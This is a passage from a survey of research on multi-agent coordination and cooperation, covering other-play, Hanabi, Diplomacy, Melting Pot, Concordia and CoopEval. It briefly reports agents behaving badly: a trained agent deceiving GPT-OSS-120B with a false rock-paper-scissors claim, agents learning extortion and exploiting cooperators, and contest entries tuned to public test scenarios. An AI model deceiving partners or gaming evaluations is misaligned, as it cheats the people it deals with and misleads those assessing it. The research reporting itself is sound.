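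The models often used the light anyway, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither reading of the light was better, then chose "on" to mean the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the natural convention was for "on" to mean the dog. Two smaller open models played the safe strategy. More capable models did not reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

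GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

Shared meanings help in some games. When the models wrote programs to play a similar game, they coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in order. But alphabetical order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Katze" comes after "Hund" in German. Meanings can also add a second plausible choice. In a new lever game, one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs.

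Hayler and colleagues then gave all players a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, instructing them to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could replace with an equivalent one. The models then consistently removed the wall. The text reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. It had less effect when the models wrote programs instead of choosing each action themselves. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have established a convention during play, and they kept choosing the safe option.

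### Partners who do follow conventions

Other-play prepares an agent for partners who also avoid arbitrary conventions. In the lever game, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing if its partner was trained with self-play. The best method therefore depends on how others trained their agents, just as Kant-Q succeeds only if the other agents also run it. Researchers also test agents with partners trained by other methods. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls this harder test inter-algorithm cross-play.

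A common approach is to train a population of self-play agents and then train another agent to do well with all of them. Fictitious co-play, a popular variant, adds earlier, less skilled versions of each self-play agent to the population. The new agent can learn to recognize several conventions and adapt, but it has no time to do so in a single round of the lever game. Its best reply to such a population is to pull one of the nine identical levers, for an average reward of 0.11.

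A population also covers only the conventions its members use. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) increases this variety by randomly relabeling the game for the agent in training but not for its partners. A partner that always pulls lever 3 then appears to the agent to pull a different lever in each episode. This method uses relabelings to teach an agent to recognize conventions it hasn't encountered, whereas other-play uses them to discourage conventions.

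In a test with ten identical levers and two rounds, the agents trained with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever. When tested with all ten possible partners, an ordinary agent scored 0.6 because it could adapt to only half of them. An agent trained with relabeling scored 1.1, which is the best possible result because an agent can only guess in the first round before copying its partner in the second.

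The gains in Hanabi were smaller. With six training partners trained with the base method used by Hu's group, relabeling raised the score with unfamiliar partners of the same kind from 13.1 to 15.4. Agents trained this way gave fewer color hints, since an unfamiliar partner might misread them. This lowered their scores with partners trained by off-belief learning, which depend on color hints. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if they had been random, so that a hint conveys only what the rules guarantee.

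### Training in many environments

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the environment instead of the partner. They trained a single policy by self-play in Overcooked, using kitchens from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different ones. A habit such as "wait at the third counter from the left" is useless in most of these kitchens, so the agents have to learn more general ways of working together.

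In five standard kitchens left out of their training, the agents did better in cross-play than agents trained in those kitchens with fictitious co-play and other methods. In 100 further kitchens that none of the agents had trained in, the agents trained in a single kitchen earned no reward.

In a study with 80 people and two of the standard kitchens, agents trained in many kitchens outperformed fictitious co-play. They scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner and learns to predict its actions, but E3T had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating. These agents also bumped into people less often, and the researchers observed them moving out of people's way even when this lost points.

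Varied environments don't remove every convention, because training still pairs each policy with its own copy. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. A convention such as "go to the northern goal" works on every map, so varying the goal positions doesn't remove it. Agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did much worse with new partners.

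Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and environments. They trained a population of self-play agents in many environments, then trained a new agent with those partners, again in many environments. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In the meeting game, with a new partner and new goal positions, it scored about twice as high as agents trained with varied environments alone. Jha's group had tried to combine varied partners and environments without success. Removing the prediction task from Zhang's method clearly lowered cross-play scores.

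In a study with 73 people, the combined method scored higher than five alternatives, including fictitious co-play and training in many kitchens alone. Participants also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in the two test kitchens, whereas most of the alternatives had. The study did not test E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get similar variety from a single environment by blocking some of its states to create virtual versions. These versions expose the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. They also report good results with human partners.

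### Hanabi with human partners

In the first test of other-play with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which scored about 24 when paired with copies of itself. In 20 comparisons, each using the same deck for both agents, the other-play agent did better in 15 and worse in three, but 45% of its games ended in three mistakes.

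*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared experts who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours with two agents that used models of human play. Both agents did better than the experts when playing with a varied group of strangers, but experts were still better partners for other experts.

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained networks to imitate the players in about 148,000 online games, then improved them with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. The table shows how well other agents did with these proxies in two-player games. The scores aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because a game with three mistakes counts as zero here, whereas Hu and colleagues let players keep the points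 they had.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a model of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning did best without using human data, so an agent can fit in fairly well with people's conventions by giving and reading hints literally. Other-play's median is much higher than its mean because it usually did well but sometimes failed completely. The best response to human play learned from only 1,858 games, and a version with access to the full dataset scored 22.59, almost as high as the proxies.

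DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games per version, so its scores are less certain. With three players, it did better than every other agent tested under the same data limits, although off-belief learning was not tested there. Telling the model the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score but made little difference with three players.

The proxies imitate members of one online community who follow a published set of conventions, and casual players may play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies in games with people.

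## Populations in which only some agents share the policy

A car maker can install one driving policy in its whole fleet, but those cars also share the road with cars that run other software. The common-policy objective *V*(*x*, *x*) covers only encounters between copies, so it does not measure how a policy behaves toward agents that use a different policy.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, two copies that always cooperate earn 30 each, and so do two copies that play tit-for-tat. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and then defects too, for a total of 9, while the unconditional cooperator earns 0. The defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 50 against the unconditional cooperator. Training on *V*(*x*, *x*) can't distinguish the two policies, because copies that always cooperate never encounter a defection, the only situation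 in which the policies act differently.

Exploration makes the problem worse. If copies sometimes defect by accident, tit-for-tat players take turns defecting after a mistake and average 2.5 per round until the next mistake, while unconditional cooperators return to 3 immediately. The common-policy objective then ranks unconditional cooperation higher, even though it has no defense against defectors. Kant-Q, which learns only from matching actions, has no reliable defense either.

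### Weighing copies and strangers

Let *f* be the chance that an agent's partner is a copy, and let *z* be the policy of everyone else. The expected return to each copy is

*F*(*x*) = *f* *V*(*x*, *x*) + (1 − *f*) *V*(*x*, *z*).

At *f* = 1 this is the common-policy objective, and at *f* = 0 it leads to an ordinary best response. Changing *x* changes what the copies do but leaves the strangers as they are, so the gradient is

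*f* (∂₁ + ∂₂)*V*(*x*, *x*) + (1 − *f*) ∂₁*V*(*x*, *z*).

Training that follows only ∂₁ in both terms does not maximize *F*. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it leads to defection at every *f*.

Suppose the strangers in that single round always defect. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a policy that cooperates with probability *x* earns 1 − *x* against them, so

*F*(*x*) = 1 + (4*f* − 1)*x* − *fx*².

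The best common policy never cooperates if *f* is at most 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2 it cooperates with probability (4*f* − 1)/(2*f*), and above 1/2 it always cooperates. The table compares what copies and defectors earn if both are equally likely to meet a copy.

| Chance of meeting a copy | Best probability of cooperating | Return to a copy | Return to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
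| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.67 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.00 |

Defectors earn *x* + *fx*² more than the copies whenever the copies cooperate at all. As before, an owner who controls only one copy would gain by switching it to defection.

The designer also has to know *f*, the fraction of partners that are copies. If only a fifth are copies, a policy that always cooperates earns 0.6, less than the 1 it would have earned by defecting. A policy trained to defect when copies were rare earns 1 once everyone runs it, although cooperation would have earned 3.

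Agents can benefit from cooperating at a much smaller *f* if they can react to their partners. In the repeated dilemma, when strangers always defect, tit-for-tat earns 30*f* + 9(1 − *f*), which beats constant defection if *f* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Unconditional cooperation beats constant defection only if *f* exceeds 1/3. Tit-for-tat players also earn more than the defectors around them if *f* exceeds 1/17.

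Copies that could reliably recognize one another would benefit even in a single round. If they cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, they earn 1 + 2*f*, more than they would earn by always defecting, for any *f* above zero.

### Homo moralis

Economists know a very similar formula, which also describes Laslier's universalizers. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent that maximizes

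(1 − κ) *V*(*x*, *y*) + κ *V*(*x*, *x*),

where *y* is the partner's strategy and κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that only universalizes. The expression is the mixture objective with κ in place of *f*, but the two numbers mean different things. The chance of meeting a copy is a fact about the population, while κ is a preference, which an agent may hold even when it knows that its partner is not a copy.

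Alger and Weibull define an index of assortativity, σ, which for a rare type is how much more likely its members are than other individuals to meet a member of that type. If a rare type plays *x* among residents who play *y*, its members meet each other with probability σ, so their average payoff is the formula above with κ = σ. The main theorem is that when preferences are private, evolution selects a degree of morality equal to σ. Under uniformly random matching, σ is zero and evolution selects selfishness, which fits the defectors' lead in the table. If copies tend to meet each other, unconditional cooperators can earn more than defectors. With the payoffs used here, they do so when σ exceeds 1/3 if cooperators are rare, and 1/2 if nearly everyone cooperates.

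*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and repairs it. It also shows that the result fails if players may settle on mixed equilibria. In that case, a stable preference, if one exists, leads to the same behavior as ordinary altruism.

With the payoffs used here, a population of homo moralis agents starts to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma at κ = 1/4 and cooperates fully from κ = 2/3. The threshold for full cooperation is higher than the 1/2 found above because the partners now cooperate too, and defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Istrate reports that homo moralis acts selfishly in this game unless κ = 1, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

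The same weighting can be written into a language model's prompt. A prompt in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instructs the model to predict its partner's action, calculate its own expected payoff and the payoff if both players adopted its strategy, and combine the two payoffs using a given weight.

The mixture objective treats the strangers' behavior as fixed, although strangers may respond to the policy they meet. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish the same lake. Two selfish people each choose an effort of 4 and get a payoff of 16. A spiteful person, who subtracts half the other's payoff from their own, fishes harder, at 4.52. A selfish partner who knows this cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful person then gets slightly more than 16, and the partner gets about 15. So what *z* does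 can depend on *x*, and a policy may gain by influencing it.

### Diplomacy among people

Work on the board game Diplomacy showed early and at large scale what training only among copies leaves out. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They need one another's help to advance, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they cooperate only through their moves. The seven scores always add up to 1, so copies of one policy average 1/7, or 14.3%, however well or badly they play. *V*(*x*, *x*) is therefore the same for every policy, as in two-player zero-sum games.

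Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players, scoring 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on records of human games, scored 11.0%, which is below an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly when one played among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

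Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had converged to an equilibrium far from human play. In Diplomacy, an order to support another unit must match that unit's move exactly, so players who expect different attacks gain nothing from trying to help each other.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the next agent, Diplodocus, which trained among more varied partners. Each simulated player maximizes its score minus λ times the distance between its policy and one that imitates people. The program draws λ at random, so some players stay close to the imitation policy and others mostly maximize their score. Diplodocus itself then plays with a low λ.

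Four programs each played 50 games in a 200-game tournament, and every game had one program and six people. The ranks include only the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Partners in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Players with varied ties to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
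| DORA | Its own copies | 13% | 32 |

DORA corresponds roughly to training at *f* = 1 and BRBot to training at *f* = 0. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament shows that DORA does poorly in games with people, but not whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. In a larger test among other programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot.

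An agent whose networks learned first from human games and then from self-play scored 15% in the test among programs, and its play drifted away from human play as training went on. Training therefore had to keep the agent close to human play throughout, not just at the start, which is possible only where enough human play has been recorded.

### Learning to infer who the partner is

Training against fixed agents can also improve how learners treat each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Each network learned only from its own reward. It played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed agents, whose randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating depended only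 on the previous round. No agent was told who its partner was.

The learners came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms tested. One was an ordinary policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the whole game, including the agent's own moves, and then favored moves that did well in simulated continuations. Mutual defection returned when the learners faced only each other, and also when they were told their partner's identity at the start.

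Recognizing copies makes cooperation easier in the calculation above but not in the second result, because the agents are trained on different objectives. A policy trained on *V*(*x*, *x*) can cooperate safely when it knows that it faces a copy. Learners that follow their own rewards don't get this benefit, because the label splits their training into two separate problems. The one against the other learner is the repeated dilemma, where such learners usually end up defecting. Without the label, an agent has to judge its partner by how the partner plays, which gives the partner a reason to cooperate.

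Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to identify which kind it faced and adapt within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means playing so that the partner does best by cooperating while the extorter takes the larger share.

William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies of this kind in 2012. When an agent's payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after those respective outcomes. A partner that always cooperates averages 1.91 per round, while the extorter averages 3.73. The partner can't do better, since constant defection would soon leave both with 1 per round.

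Two extorters playing each other also end up defecting permanently, so each would gain by cooperating more. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative. With the policy-gradient method, however, the agents later went back to defecting in some of the five runs of this last stage. The full mixture gave steadier results. The evidence comes from one two-player game and very small networks.

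The idea builds on the 2024 study by Meulemans and colleagues, which used two kinds of learner. Naive learners updated their policies after each batch of games, while learning-aware agents observed many batches and could see how their partners changed. Learning-aware agents cooperated with each other when the group also included naive learners, but kept defecting when it did not. Constant defection was not an equilibrium when naive learners were present, because an agent could earn more by steering them toward cooperation.

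As a result, the other agents extorted the naive learners in the dilemma. In a game where two players pick apples but must also clean a river for the apples to grow, the naive learners did more of the cleaning. They still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods.

### Three ways to train a language model

Piche and colleagues, whose greedy and cooperative language models appeared earlier, wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier helped to develop for small networks. An agent's advantage *A* in a round measures how much better it did from that round on than in comparable games. Training on individual rewards weights agent 1's action in round *t* by its own advantage *A*¹ₜ. Training on summed rewards weights it by *A*¹ₜ + *A*²ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

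*A*¹ₜ + βγ *A*²ₜ · (the sum of γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*¹ₖ over earlier rounds *k*).

The sum measures how well agent 1 has fared so far. The method builds reciprocity into the update by also reinforcing actions that help the partner when the sum is positive and actions that hurt the partner when it is negative. With the prisoner's dilemma settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an advantage of −2 in the only earlier round gives the partner's advantage a weight of −0.81. The agents also played about half their training games against earlier versions of themselves.

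The table shows the average points per round that the agent in each row earned against the partner in each column in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game. The Advantage Alignment agents started from the same model as the other two kinds and also used eight seeds.

| Agent trained on | Against individual rewards | Against summed rewards | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
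| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

If we put these figures into the mixture objective and assume all strangers are greedy, Advantage Alignment is the best of the three when the chance of meeting a copy is between about 8% and 51%. Individual rewards do better below that range, and summed rewards do better above it. The exact limits are uncertain because results varied a good deal between seeds.

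The last column matters more for stability. Among agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a greedy agent earns 30.0, while another Advantage Alignment agent in its place would earn 41.6, so an owner has no reason to switch to the greedy policy. Among agents trained on summed rewards, switching to the greedy policy raises an agent's return slightly, from 49.9 to 50.6.

Piche and colleagues ran a harder test of this by freezing an agent and training a new one to earn as much as possible against it. The new agents learned to cooperate with frozen Advantage Alignment agents. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to cheat. Coin values in this game depend on rock-paper-scissors hands, and the new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins.

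When the reciprocal term was removed, every run turned greedy, even though agents still played against older versions of the policy. These older versions are much less varied than the random strangers that Weis and colleagues used, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that variety was the reason. The older versions did help when combined with the reciprocal term. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, agents trained with the term but without older versions averaged 82.7, about what greedy play earns, compared with 111.4 for the full method.

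### The price of guarding against strangers

Advantage Alignment needed no more computing time than ordinary training, about 48 hours on one high-end processor for each run of Trust-and-Split, but it was less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on a model from another family broke down into malformed output. The finished agent doesn't need its partner's advantages, but training does, and a developer can compute these for its own copies but not for a competitor's product.

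Every method here also depends on which agents outside the shared policy are used in training. Random players with one round of memory, imitations of human Diplomacy players and earlier versions of the policy reflect very different assumptions about *z*. Evaluation suites therefore test trained agents with partners they did not encounter in training.

The mixture objective can also hurt strangers who cooperate, because it counts only what the copies earn. If strangers always cooperate in the one-shot dilemma, the best common policy defects against everyone until *f* exceeds 2/5 and cooperates fully only once *f* reaches 2/3. The trained agents also tended to exploit cooperators. In the game with hats, books and balls, Advantage Alignment agents earned 134.0 against unconditional cooperators, who got 102.7. Weis and colleagues' learners mostly defected against fixed players that did not retaliate.

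A designer could give the stranger's return equal weight. Against a stranger who always cooperates, the two returns in the one-shot dilemma add up to 5 + *x*, so the policy would cooperate. Against a stranger who always defects, they add up to 2 + 3*x*, so the policy would still cooperate and earn nothing. To protect harmless strangers without rewarding defectors, the policy would have to tell them apart, which it cannot do in a single anonymous encounter.

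## Measuring cooperation with unfamiliar co-players

A training curve shows how well agents do with the partners they trained with. They may earn a high return because they cooperate well in general or because they have adapted to one another's habits, and the curve looks the same either way. For example, the Hanabi agents that scored about 24 with their own copies scored only 2.5 with agents from other training runs.

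Most of machine learning avoids this problem by testing systems on data they did not see in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that this is laborious for a single agent, because building one new test environment takes about as much work as designing a new computer game. Testing several agents can take less work, because replacing some of the players creates a new task on the same map.

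A test of cooperation with unfamiliar co-players should pair agents with players they never trained with. It should keep the map and rules from training, so that any drop in performance comes from the new players. It also needs a rule for whose rewards count. Melting Pot, an evaluation suite by Leibo and colleagues, provides all of these.

### The Melting Pot procedure

The design starts from the example of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars should therefore do well in a range of social situations, cope with unfamiliar drivers, and pass a universalization test ("what if everyone behaved like that?").

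Melting Pot calls the environment, with its map, objects and rules, the substrate. The agents under test are the focal players, and the unfamiliar agents are the background players. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario. An evaluation has four steps:

1. Researchers train agents on the substrate by any method they like, without access to the background players. The result is a focal population, a set of policies from which the evaluator can draw.
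2. For each scenario, the evaluator assigns *m* of the *N* places to focal players and the rest to background players.
3. The evaluator draws a policy for each focal place independently, so one policy can fill several places. Background policies fill the remaining places.
4. All players complete a number of episodes without updating their policies.

The score is the focal per-capita return,

(1/*m*) × the sum of the expected returns of the *m* focal players.

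Drawing each player's network independently penalizes fixed specialization, as Leibo and colleagues intended. Suppose two networks have learned to divide two tasks, so that one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. They succeed every time in training, but two independent draws pick the same network half the time, and then the pair fails. Agents can still divide the work during the episode, in response to what the others are doing.

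The background players are also trained with reinforcement learning, but often with special rewards. For example, the designers reward cleaning to produce a player that cleans a river. For more complicated behavior, a short script switches a network between skills it has learned, which can produce a player that cleans only while others are cleaning. The designers then run 10 to 30 episodes to check that each player behaves as intended.

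### Three tests in one game

In the substrate Clean Up, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. A river slowly fills with pollution, and beyond a certain level no apples grow. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would prefer to collect apples while the others clean.

A scenario is in visitor mode when background players outnumber focal players, and in resident mode when focal players are the majority. In universalization mode, the evaluator samples one policy and uses it for every player. Clean Up has scenarios in all three modes.

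| Mode | Focal players | Background players | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 3 | 4 that clean and rarely eat | Eating, because others already do the cleaning |
| Resident | 4 | 3 that eat and never clean | Continuing to clean despite the free riders |
| Universalization | 7 copies of one policy | None | Doing some of both |

A policy that only eats scores low in universalization mode because the river stays dirty, and one that only cleans scores low because it collects no apples. In a symmetric game, this mode measures *V*(*x*, *x*), averaged over the policies *x* that the evaluator might draw. A lone visitor using *x* among players that all use *z* earns *V*(*x*, *z*).

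Other scenarios test for more specific weaknesses. In one, four background players eat for 250 steps, then clean for 250, and continue to alternate. A focal policy that resembles grim trigger would stop cooperating because the others don't clean in the first phase, although it would do better by cleaning while they eat and eating while they clean.

Leibo and colleagues note that the universalization test needs no outside agents, so researchers could include it in training, and it would then no longer measure generalization. They keep it because it helps diagnose failures. The test only repeats the training conditions for a single shared network without agent labels, but it is more informative for separate networks that have specialized. If a shared network reads agent labels, the evaluator has to give all copies the same label, because otherwise the network can fall back on the division of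 labor it learned in training.

### What the first tests found

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version that maximized individual reward and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial version that maximized the group's average reward. They trained a separate group of agents on each substrate, for a billion steps per agent.

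Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In the stag hunt, two of the three prosocial algorithms did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but came closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had only learned how to cooperate with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

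In the universalization test, all players run the same policy. One algorithm scored low on this test in a game where players keep two linked chemical cycles running, although it did well in training and in the other test scenarios. Some of its agents had specialized in one part of the task and relied on others to do the rest.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so that players in one game can have different observations and actions. The paper describes the protocol's resident and visitor modes. Its new list of Clean Up scenarios has no universalization test.

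Prosocial agents again did worse overall but had the best results in several games, including Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The ranking of the three algorithms changed, with the simplest moving from last to first. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a module that rescales the learning signal, which the simplest algorithm lacked in 2021 but that year's winner already had. Such comparisons can therefore reflect an engineering detail as much as an algorithm's capacity for cooperation.

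### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open competition on four Melting Pot substrates: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a game about claiming territory, and one in which 16 players with different tastes decide which berries to plant. More than 600 people took part. In the final evaluation, 23 teams competed on 51 scenarios whose background players they could not inspect. Eight scored above the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

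For ten days before the final evaluation, the teams received scores on 12 of its 51 scenarios. They didn't see the background players' code, but they could use the scores to tune their agents somewhat to those scenarios.

The winning team had written rules by hand for the specific substrates. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined what the contest scores measured. The contest data included labels for the social abilities that each scenario was supposed to require. The paper used these labels and the results in a statistical model to estimate each entry's level of each ability, assuming that success becomes more likely as an ability exceeds what the scenario demands.

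The top entries were especially likely to score high in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, while some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have optimized for situations where cooperation brought little advantage. Their estimates depend on labels that they say need refinement, but the results suggest that a higher rank did not reliably indicate greater cooperativeness.

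The contest defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but its ranking used only the focal players' returns. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares these returns with those of the background players and supports using other measures alongside the mean focal return.

### Concordia: negotiating in words

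Language models can play games conducted entirely in conversation, where an agent may attempt anything it can describe. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended the Melting Pot approach to such agents. In Concordia, a language model acts as game master. It reads what each agent tries to do, determines what happens, and tells the agents what they observe.

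The evaluation took place as a contest in 2024, with five settings:

- Friends agree on a pub, although they prefer different ones and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

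The organizers changed the time, place and number of players between scenarios. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, and added some with uncooperative partners to check whether agents could adapt.

All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They submitted only the surrounding code that manages memory, prompts and calculations. This kept teams with more money from winning with a stronger model. After a development phase with public scenarios, each agent faced 14 held-out scenarios as a resident and as a visitor.

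The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario but stayed below 0.5 in most. Only five entries did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, an agent designed to act rationally. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, the expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each. With only 14 scenarios, it is hard to separate the effects of these demands from those of other features of the same scenarios.

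The five leading entries and the baseline then played one another. The entry that had ranked first came last of the six by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and fourth by three other methods based on voting rules. One entry came first by all four methods, though it had previously ranked fourth by Elo.

Several participants reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final one, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant output, so some failures had little to do with cooperation. The results come from code built around one small model and are weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

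### CoopEval: changing the rules of the game

Agents may also score low in a dilemma because the game gives them no way to make cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when the rules do give them a way. The researchers used four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and six model versions from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts told every model to maximize its own points, and the researchers tried all combinations of models.

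In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Defecting was the correct response to the instructions, so this result doesn't show that the models can't cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that leave every original action available. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. The mechanisms work as follows:

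- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. Under grim trigger, cooperation is stable in this game from a probability of 1/2.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see their new partner's record. A second version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
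- **Contracts.** Players agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2, it keeps only 1 point and the partner gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection process in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

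| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each provably sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that need them. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the proof does not predict how much the models will cooperate. Results varied considerably between games, and the order of the three best mechanisms is uncertain. Reputation was clearly less effective than contracts or mediation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet, the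 opposite of what a reputation system should encourage.

The selection process shows that cooperation under the other three mechanisms can survive competition among these six models, but not whether it would survive a new model trained to exploit them.

### How the choice of partners decides the winner

Scores in mixed-motive games depend on who else is playing. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, the small Qwen model ranked second among six models when all were equally common. After selection changed the mix of models in the population, it ranked second to last, although the model was the same.

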